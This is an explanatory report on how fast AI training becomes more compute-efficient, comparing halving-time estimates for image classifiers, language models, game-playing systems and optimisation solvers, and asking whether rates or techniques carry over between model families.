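# How fast AI models become more compute-efficient, and whether gains in one kind of model carry over to another

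## What efficiency progress is, and what it means for it to carry over

AI models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them, and partly because developers learn to use computation more efficiently. Such efficiency gains are usually called algorithmic progress, though the term tends to include better training data as well as better algorithms. Researchers have estimated the speed of this progress in image classifiers, language models, image generators and game-playing systems. Their estimates differ widely, in part because the studies measure different things. Forecasters often want a rate for a kind of model that hasn't been studied, so they borrow the rate measured for another kind.

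### Measuring efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. OpenAI's table of efficiency records puts AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The largest recent training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, according to figures from the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

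Counting operations instead of dollars excludes savings from cheaper chips and better-run data centres, and the difference can be large. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, fell 10-fold over four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold in less than a year.

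Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets per unit of compute, with the hardware held fixed. It is hard to measure because performance has no natural unit. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. They instead fix a level of performance and measure how much compute it takes to get there, much as a computer scientist compares two sorting algorithms by the steps each needs for the same list. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also defines it as a ratio of FLOP between two algorithms. If the old method needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^20, the gain is 4.

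Researchers can also measure an efficiency gain by comparing the old and new methods' curves of loss against compute. Loss is a model's average prediction error, and it tends to fall smoothly as compute grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. Its simplest form is L(C) = E + A·C^(−b), where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. If a new method has a gain of G, it reaches the same loss with compute C as the old method does with G × C, which forecasters call the effective compute. On a plot against the logarithm of compute, the new method's curve is the old one shifted left by log G. Anson Ho describes gains this way in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but warns that the picture is oversimplified, because a method may also change the slope, and its gain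 then depends on how much compute the developer uses. Scaling laws are also regularities in past data, and Bengio and colleagues caution that they may break down beyond the observed range.

Studies report the speed of progress either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. Some authors call the halving time a "doubling time" because efficiency doubles over the same period. With a halving time of h months, a year contains 12/h halvings, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image classifiers gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times a year. Nine months gives about 2.5 and eight months about 2.8. Compounding widens these differences, and after five years the total gains are roughly 13, 102 and 181 times.

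A yearly efficiency gain of F times corresponds to a halving time of h = 12/log₂(F) months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three published figures for language models as halving times. The research group Epoch AI's figure is 8 months, a guess of about four times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, converts to about 6 months, and a threefold yearly gain from a study of prices converts to about 7½ months. The similarity of these figures is only weak evidence that they agree, because a fall in the price of using models and a fall in the compute needed to train them are different quantities.

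Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to produce a model, and inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run the finished model. Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems would cost to run. In a quick check on image classifiers, they found inference efficiency improving at a similar pace, with doubling times of 15 and 13 months at two levels of accuracy. But training and inference efficiency need not improve together. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering use more compute per answer, so a developer may reach a given score with less training compute but more inference compute. Anyone who counts only training compute will overstate the efficiency gain by leaving out the extra compute used for each answer.

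Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability, and it is fairly easy to observe. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line through the models that set a new low in training compute at some level of capability. Frontier progress is how much better algorithms improve the most capable models at a given compute budget. Measuring it requires estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach today's best performance, which nobody has tried. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this unobserved progress is larger than the observed kind. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it matched the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A measurement that starts with AlphaGo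 would miss that gain.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more compute-intensive "teacher". According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, leaving out the compute used to train the teacher, as is usual. That is a large gain in catch-up progress, but Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because someone must already have built the teacher.

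### Four families of model

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Training raises the probability of the correct label. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and the standard scores are top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's best guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses. In Hernandez and Brown's study, AlexNet's level was 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Training compute is the number of operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs, or passes through the collection. Training may take dozens of epochs. A new method can therefore save compute by using fewer operations per image or fewer passes.

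An autoregressive language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and it generates text one token at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Compute goes mostly into processing training text, which takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), and datasets now contain trillions of tokens.

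That describes pretraining. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from this refinement. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, do reflect such gains, but developers can train models specifically to do well on them.

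Falling loss alone does not measure efficiency either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments, but does not separate their contributions.

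Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it over a handful to hundreds of steps. Prediction error is a poor guide to how good the pictures look, so researchers often use FID (Fréchet inception distance). They run generated and real images through a classifier network and compare the statistics of the features it extracts, and a lower score is better. Training uses compute on many noisy versions of each image, but generation also takes a lot of compute because every step runs the network again. Distillation of diffusion models often means training a model to do in a few steps what its teacher model does in many. Some text generators also work by diffusion, and revise many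 tokens at each step instead of writing one after another.

Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learn by playing against themselves. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and predicts who will win and which moves a search through possible continuations will favour. OpenAI Five, built for the team video game Dota 2, used no such search and learned directly which actions led to reward. Researchers measure these systems by how often they beat a reference opponent, or by an Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses. Much of the compute goes into playing the games that become the training data. A method that learns as much from fewer games therefore saves compute on generating data, a step that training a classifier doesn't involve.

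### Two senses of carrying over

The claim that efficiency gains carry over from image classifiers to language models can mean two things. One is rate transfer, where the speed of progress in classifiers predicts the speed of progress in language models. The other is technique transfer, where a method that saves compute in classifiers also saves it in language models. The two are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other.

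In an invented example, the compute needed to reach a fixed classification accuracy falls 16-fold over four years, halving every 12 months, and a new kind of network layer accounts for a factor of 4 of that. The compute needed to train image generators also falls 16-fold over the same years, but entirely through better choices about how much noise to add; the new layer doesn't help them. A forecaster who applied the classifiers' rate to image generators would be exactly right, although no technique had carried over. In language models, the new layer also cuts compute by a factor of 4, and other discoveries cut it by a further factor of 64, so the compute they need falls 256-fold, halving every six months. The technique has carried over, but a forecaster who applied the classifiers' rate to language models would underestimate the reduction by a factor of 16.

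Evidence for rate transfer has to come from trends in both families, measured in the same way. The best evidence for technique transfer would be an experiment that adds a single method to models of both kinds and changes nothing else. The two claims are somewhat related, because rates would tend to move together if most savings came from general-purpose methods that developers everywhere adopted quickly. Hernandez and Brown credit the gains in classifiers mainly to sparser connections, batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside a network), shortcuts that let signals skip layers, automated search for better designs, and better choices of model size. They describe all of these as relatively task-agnostic, but allow that the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, including certain reasoning tasks.

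The families differ in ways that make both claims uncertain. Some methods work for only one training objective, so a rule for how much noise to add is of no use to a classifier that learns from clean pictures. Differences in data matter at least as much. EfficientNet-b0, the last classifier in Hernandez and Brown's series, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Most of the saving came from making 22 times fewer passes through ImageNet, and each pass used half as much compute. A language model trained on most of its text only once has few passes to cut. It can gain from better text, though, and Epoch AI argues that most of the recent progress in language models may have come from better data. A study that retrains classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures excludes such gains by design, so its rate would not be comparable with a language-model rate even if the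 algorithms had improved equally fast.

A gain may also depend on scale. The largest recent training runs used more than 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet's, and a method that helps at the bottom of that range may do little at the top, where few people can afford to test it. The metrics are also hard to compare. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, loss has a minimum that nobody knows, and an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to other players. Halving the compute needed to reach a certain FID and halving the compute needed to reach a certain loss are both twofold gains, but it is hard to say what else they have in common.

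Using the same measure in one study, Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for image classifiers but every four to six months for machine translation, which they tracked over a much shorter period. In its summary of the work, OpenAI expects similar rates mainly on similar tasks, meaning those within the same subfields, with comparable investment and general agreement that progress has been substantial. Some forecasters have nonetheless applied the image-classifier rate to AI far beyond such tasks.

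## Retraining newer models to match an older one

The 16-month halving time for image classifiers comes from an experiment that Hernandez and Brown published in 2020, the first of its kind for neural networks. They trained later classifiers until each one matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet.

### The ImageNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown first trained AlexNet by its original recipe, which took 90 passes through ImageNet and gave 79.1% top-5 accuracy. They then trained more than a dozen later designs, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and noted the first pass at which each one did at least as well as AlexNet. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process an image, or about 69 billion per image over 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion and, according to its developers, matched AlexNet after 4 passes, for a total of about 1.6 billion per image, which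 is 44 times less. (Learning from an image takes more operations than processing it, but by about the same factor for both networks, so the ratio holds.) The trend includes only models that, when released, needed less compute to match AlexNet than any earlier model. AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 are 84 months apart, and a 44-fold fall is 5.46 halvings, so the end points alone give a halving time of 15.4 months.

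The 44-fold gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% by pass 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step, matters even more. Hernandez and Brown kept AlexNet's original schedule, but when they made the learning rate fall smoothly for the newer designs instead of in sudden drops, those designs' measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with little effect on their final accuracy. More tuning could have increased the gain further, because researchers had built the newer designs for high final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly. Over seven years, such errors change the estimated rate only modestly. A 30-fold gain means that efficiency doubled every 17 months, and a 22-fold gain would mean every 19 months.

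As a check, Hernandez and Brown also used ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%, as a target. EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached it with the least compute. They report a halving time of 17 months. But the tenfold fall in compute over four years implies about 14 months, and the compute figures in OpenAI's list of records differ by a factor of 23, which would imply 11 or 12. The results for the two targets therefore agree less closely than the reported 16 and 17 months suggest.

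The 15-month figure for inference comes from a version of ShuffleNet, a 2017 classifier designed for phones, which matched AlexNet with 18 times less compute per image. The ShuffleNet that set a record for training used only 5.5 times less compute per image, so the 18-fold saving presumably belongs to a smaller version, and the classifier that takes the least compute to run isn't necessarily the one that takes the least to train.

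### Translation, Go and Dota 2

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown did not retrain any models. They used published compute figures and estimated how far into its training the newer system matched the older one. In translation, the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total and matched the older seq2seq system about a fifth of the way through training. Seq2seq had used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, so the saving is about 61-fold. In Go, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than the run for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the saving is about 8-fold.

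| Systems compared | Task | Fall in compute | Period | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, EfficientNet-b0 | Image classification | 44× | 7 years | 15 months |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | Image classification | 10× | 4 years | 14 months |
| Seq2seq, Transformer | Translation | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT, Transformer | Translation, higher score | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
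| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five, its rerun | Dota 2 | 5× | 3 months | 1.3 months |

The halving times in the last column depend on how the time between runs is counted, so they don't reliably rank the families, though games appear fastest and vision slowest. The Dota 2 row is the clearest example. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five had used about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the time it beat the world champions on April 13, 2019, and a rerun that ended on July 12 used 1.3 × 10^22. The two runs finished three months apart, but Hernandez and Brown count two months and get a halving time of 25 days. The original run had lasted ten months, so the two runs started about eleven months apart. Measured from start to start, the halving time is nearly five months.

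The factor of 5 is doubtful too. During the original run, OpenAI repeatedly changed the network and carried over what it had learned, while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. The rerun started with the final design and rules, so part of the reduction in compute came from hindsight. Both figures leave out the compute used to play the games, which was most of the total.

Even in the image-classifier series, short windows give very different halving times, so whether vision appears to improve faster or slower than Go depends on which two models are compared. MobileNet, released in April 2017, needed 11 times less compute than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet, released that July, needed 21 times less. That pair gives a halving time of under three months, shorter than for translation or Go. ShuffleNet's second version, released a year later, needed 25 times less. The two ShuffleNets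 give a halving time of almost four years, far longer than for Go.

The choice of which pairs of models to compare adds a bias, because a short series that ends at a breakthrough such as the Transformer will show fast progress. Hernandez and Brown say that the Go and Dota 2 rates belong to a different regime, since the progress on each came largely from one research group over a short time.

They also argue, though, that Go would need only a further threefold gain over the next five years to outpace vision. It may well have achieved this. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training (a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor). ELF OpenGo had taken about 74 on the same type of chip, so KataGo needed roughly 50 times less compute. Against Leela Zero, another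 replication, Wu claims only that KataGo is at least 10 times as efficient. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and multiplying it by AlphaZero's 8-fold gain would combine figures measured from different starting systems.

### What produced the gains, and where else they might apply

Hernandez and Brown put rough numbers on some of the techniques they credit for the progress in vision:

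- Batch normalization had cut the compute needed to match Inception, a 2014 classifier, 14-fold in an earlier study.
- Sparser connections were the main idea behind GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet.
- Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy saved a factor of 2.1.
- Automated design search produced EfficientNet, which needed 1.8 times less than ShuffleNet.

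ShuffleNet and EfficientNet also use shortcuts between layers, but there is no separate estimate of how much compute these save. The four factors multiply to about 230, five times the total gain, so they must overlap or depend on the target. Hernandez and Brown warn that gains combine unpredictably. They tested few components separately by removing them, and relied partly on what each design's inventors credited for the gains, although inventors have a reason to stress what is new. Shrinking ResNet-50 saves compute mostly by fitting the network to an easy target. EfficientNet's saving excludes the compute used to search for the design, because the method counts only the final training run.

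Hernandez and Brown call it a "highly interesting open question" whether the trend generalizes. They suspect that vision, language and games would show similar rates, but they are less confident of this than for closely similar tasks. Even so, they apply the vision gain to the largest training runs of any kind. The compute used in those runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they multiply this by the 25-fold efficiency gain in vision up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. But the largest runs included AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which are not image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown call the estimate speculative and think 25 is probably too low, partly because translation, Go and Dota 2 improved faster, though those rates were measured over short periods. Ajeya Cotra later used the 16-month figure as one anchor for a forecast of far more capable AI.

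KataGo is better evidence about techniques than about how fast efficiency improves. Wu separates improvements that might help in other domains from those specific to Go, such as training the network to predict who will own each point on the board. One of the general improvements lets distant parts of the board influence each other inside the network, and Wu notes that a similar idea had already worked in image classification. But even another board game may not benefit equally from the same techniques. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

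### Counting samples instead of compute

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, also held performance fixed, but counted samples instead of operations. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. Dorner took the numbers from training curves in published papers rather than retraining any models. The number of samples needed halved every 10 to 18 months on 57 Atari games. In simulated movement tasks, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

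Dorner calls these rates comparable to those for compute in deep learning, but they measure savings in samples rather than compute. Total compute is the number of samples multiplied by the compute used per sample, and a method can reduce one by increasing the other. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 Atari program, more than 10 times as sample-efficient by changing its settings so that it learned more often from stored experience. One such version used 32 times as much compute per sample. If its saving in samples was tenfold, its total compute roughly tripled. Dorner says that most of the improvements in the study added far less compute than this, and that the successive versions of DQN kept the same network size. A rate for samples may therefore be close to a rate for compute in some cases, but converting one into the other requires knowing the compute per sample.

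KataGo searched less per move than AlphaZero so that it could play more games with the same compute. AlphaZero explored about 800 continuations before each move. At the start of training, KataGo explored 600 on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. Its developer, David Wu, chose this because each game gives only one final result to learn from. Counting games would miss the saving, because each KataGo game took less compute.

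Whether compute efficiency or sample efficiency matters more depends on where the experience comes from. Simulators can produce a billion frames for about $25, whereas a robot gathers experience slowly and sometimes breaks. The most ambitious Atari projects increased their use of samples 450-fold after 2015 because samples had become so cheap. Developers had little reason to use fewer, so a later shift of attention to sample efficiency could look like faster algorithmic progress.

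### Older comparisons of algorithms

Researchers compared old and new algorithms on fixed problems long before they did so with neural networks. In linear programming, a solver finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear, for example the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional needs. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers. For *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. Multiplied together, the speed-ups between successive versions came to a factor of about 29,000 from 1991 to 2007, so solving time halved every 13 months on average. A single release in 1998 contributed a factor of more than 10, when the developers added about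 thirty years' worth of published theory.

For linear programming, Bixby reports a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2004. This means the compute needed halved every 16 months, the same rate as for image classifiers, over a period more than twice as long as the ImageNet series. Bixby found essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. Hernandez and Brown add that Bixby ran Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to show large gains.

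Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at a wider range of problems, including chess, Go, physics simulations and factoring large numbers. Gains from algorithms in these areas were typically 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She often estimated the algorithms' share by subtraction. For example, chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace estimated how much of that would have come from faster computers and credited the rest to software. She could not separate the effects of hardware and software for factoring.

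Grace warns that her estimates are probably optimistic, since people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. One of her examples is SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They improved by 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions, doubling every 5 to 14 years, but surveys using problems chosen afterwards found much faster progress. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared modern solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern ones, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But according to a review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), only 30 to 43% of algorithms outpaced hardware on inputs of moderate size.

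### Easy and hard targets

VGG-11, one of the classifiers in Hernandez and Brown's study, shows how much the measured gain depends on the target. It needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, so at that target it counts as a step backwards. But VGG-11 went on to reach about 87%, while AlexNet had almost stopped improving at 79%. No amount of extra training would have got AlexNet to 87%, so at that target VGG-11's gain would be unlimited. Neither result is a good measure of how much better VGG-11 was. Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases.

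Solver researchers have tested this effect more thoroughly. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer. On problems that both could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. But the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection within a day, while the new ones typically solved those 149 in under two minutes. The average speed-up for the whole collection therefore depends on how failures are counted. If each failure counts as taking exactly the time limit, the speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If each counts as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit, the speed-up is 8,125. Over 20 years,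 speed-ups of 37 and 8,125 correspond to halving times of 46 and 18 months, even though the software and problems are the same.

Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold speed-up and the share of newly solvable problems separately. They also write that the step from unsolvable to solved almost always comes from better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, after which only hardware helps much. No solver could handle one huge linear program when researchers published it in 2008. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and 16.5 hours about a decade later, a 200-fold gain including hardware. Koch and colleagues call the initial step from unsolvable to solved "infinite progress in the first year". Such differences may help explain why broad summaries are so vague. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*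 (2026) puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude.

An easy target also eventually leaves little room for improvement. EfficientNet-b0 needs only four passes through the training data to match AlexNet, so further savings in passes are limited. Dorner calculates that if the trend for one simulated walking task continued, learning it would take only one sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

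Harder targets did not always give faster rates in Dorner's results, so a target's difficulty doesn't show which way a study is biased. In all five movement tasks with exact positions, the higher of two target scores gave the faster rate. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the halving time was 24 months at 1,000 points and 8 months at 3,000. On Atari, however, it was 11 months for DQN's score and 18 months for the score of C51, a stronger successor. Higher targets are often first reached later, which leaves fewer records to fit. The record for matching C51 changed only once in three years, and Dorner's estimate of the halving time ranged from 1.2 to 43 months depending on the fitting method. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later avoided choosing a single target by fitting a formula to published results at many levels of accuracy.

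## Statistical fits to published results in image classification and language

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated progress statistically from published results instead of retraining models. They collected the accuracy, date and compute of many models and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on scale and year. Two years later, a team that included both of them applied the same approach to language models. Together, the two studies provide the closest like-for-like comparison of rates of progress in two kinds of model.

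### Adding time to a scaling law

An ordinary scaling law describes models trained by one method. For language models, researchers often give it separate terms for model size and data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues let the methods improve by multiplying each term by a factor that shrinks every year:

L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−μt) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−νt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a starting date. E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. A and B set the size of the errors from a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow, and μ and ν set how quickly they shrink each year if N and D stay the same.

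The first error term equals A·(N·e^(μt/α))^(−α), so a year of better methods reduces it as much as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(μ/α) would. A year of better methods also reduces the data term as much as multiplying the amount of data, D, by e^(ν/β) would. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(μ/α + ν/β) a year, and the halving time is ln 2/(μ/α + ν/β) years.

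An invented example with a one-term loss formula shows how the fit separates methods from scale. A 2018 model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 4.00, and another 2018 model trained with ten times as much compute has a loss of 3.57. Tenfold compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.05. A 2020 model trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 3.62, which is 9.5% lower than the first model's, so the natural log of the loss fell by 0.05 a year. Dividing that rate by the exponent gives 0.05/0.05 = 1, so a year of better methods lowers the loss as much as multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. Over the two years the gain is 7.4-fold, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.3 months.

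The answer depends heavily on the second model. If its loss had been 3.18, the exponent would be 0.10, and the same improvement between 2018 and 2020 would be equivalent to only 1.6 times as much compute a year, a halving time of almost 17 months. Anything that distorts the measured effect of compute therefore also distorts the measured rate of algorithmic progress. In real data, compute budgets grow over time, so the fit relies on the few models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their time.

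### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu used about a hundred models tested on ImageNet, with at most three from any one paper. They estimated training compute from each network's design and the number of images it processed, or from training time on known chips. They left out reimplementations of older models and any model designed by automated search, a rule that would exclude EfficientNet.

Their formula predicts top-1 accuracy as the product of two fractions, one for compute and one for data. Each fraction is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fitted values are:

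- for compute, x = 0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154·ln(c), where t is the number of years since 2012 and c is training compute as a multiple of AlexNet's
- for data, x = 1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063·ln(d), where d is the number of training images as a multiple of ImageNet's 1.28 million

For AlexNet itself, t and both logarithms are zero. The predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%.

Dividing the yearly coefficient for compute by the scale coefficient gives 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, which means a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 9 months, the average from refitting the formula to random resamples of the data. Their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

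The 9-month figure applies only to the compute fraction. The compute needed for a particular accuracy can fall much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and in under a month for 88%. The data fraction probably explains the difference. With ImageNet's pictures alone, that fraction stays below 88% until about 2023, so under the formula, no amount of compute could reach 88% accuracy before then.

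More than 75% of the contribution from algorithms came through better use of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study. The yearly coefficient for data, 0.019, is too small to distinguish from zero. But more than half of the models had exactly the same training images, so there was little variation in data to fit. One of the study's authors says in the LessWrong discussion of the summary that this makes the estimate for data highly uncertain.

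Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, to divide the credit among algorithms, compute and data. Each factor's contribution depends on which others have already changed. Suppose an old model scores 60%, and better algorithms alone would raise its score to 70%, more compute alone to 68%, and both together to 76%. Algorithms add 10 points if they come first and 8 if they come second. Their Shapley value is the average, 9 points, and compute gets the other 7. With three factors, the average covers all six possible orders.

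By this method, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and compute accounts for 35%. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a much larger and later classifier, the estimates are 34% for algorithms, 41% for compute and 25% for data. Epoch AI's rough overall split is 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These are shares of the improvement that the formula predicts, so any error in the formula also affects them.

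The shares also don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter objects that compute causes algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Another replies that most of these experiments are small, so halting only the largest training runs would not slow algorithmic progress much.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and 231 of the models came with enough information to use. They compared the models by perplexity on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. They tried about 90 variants of the formula, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant sets E to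 zero because the data were too poor to estimate it.

The often-quoted halving time of 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14, comes from the March 2024 preprint. Ho and colleagues later rechecked their data and corrected errors. In the published version, their preferred variant of the formula gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and all the variants together give 7.5 months. The abstract rounds the combined figure to 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22. This interval is wider than the preprint's mainly because it includes differences between the variants' estimates.

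In the published fit, α is 0.083, μ is −0.001, β is 0.030 and ν is 0.038. The saving in parameters is therefore about zero, while effective data grows at a rate of 0.038/0.030, or 1.27 a year on a log scale. Together, these rates give a halving time of 6.6 months, slightly longer than the median of 6.1 months from resampled data. The split between parameters and data is unreliable. Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains to parameters, while the overall rate was much more stable.

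If the compute needed halved every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, it fell about 22,000-fold over those nine years. This is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. It would be about 30-fold with a halving time of 22 months and 2^54, or about 2 × 10^16, with one of 2 months, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of such fast rates.

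They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which is slightly under two-thirds of the total growth in effective compute on a log scale. A Shapley analysis likewise attributes most of the improvement, 60 to 95%, to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution by letting their formula give Transformers a lower loss than other models of the same size, data and date. Most of those other models were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a log scale, this is about 23% of all the algorithmic gains since 2014, or nearly two years of progress. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in translation is much larger, but it compares the Transformer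 with a single system from 2014 and includes all the other improvements made in between.

### Nine months and eight months

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Perplexity on three text collections |
| Halving time | 9 months | 8 months |
| Interval | 4 to 25 months (95%) | 5 to 14 (preprint, 95%); 2 to 22 (published, 90%) |
| Credit to algorithms | About 45% | 5 to 40% |
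| Where most savings appear | Compute | Training data |

The two halving times are close, but the intervals are so wide that the true rates could differ greatly. Even with the preprint's narrower interval, a rough calculation that assumes independent errors allows the halving time for image classifiers to be anywhere from a third to more than three times the halving time for language models. Halving times of 5 and 15 months would be compatible with both studies. Over five years, a 5-month halving time gives a 4,096-fold gain, and a 15-month halving time gives a 16-fold gain.

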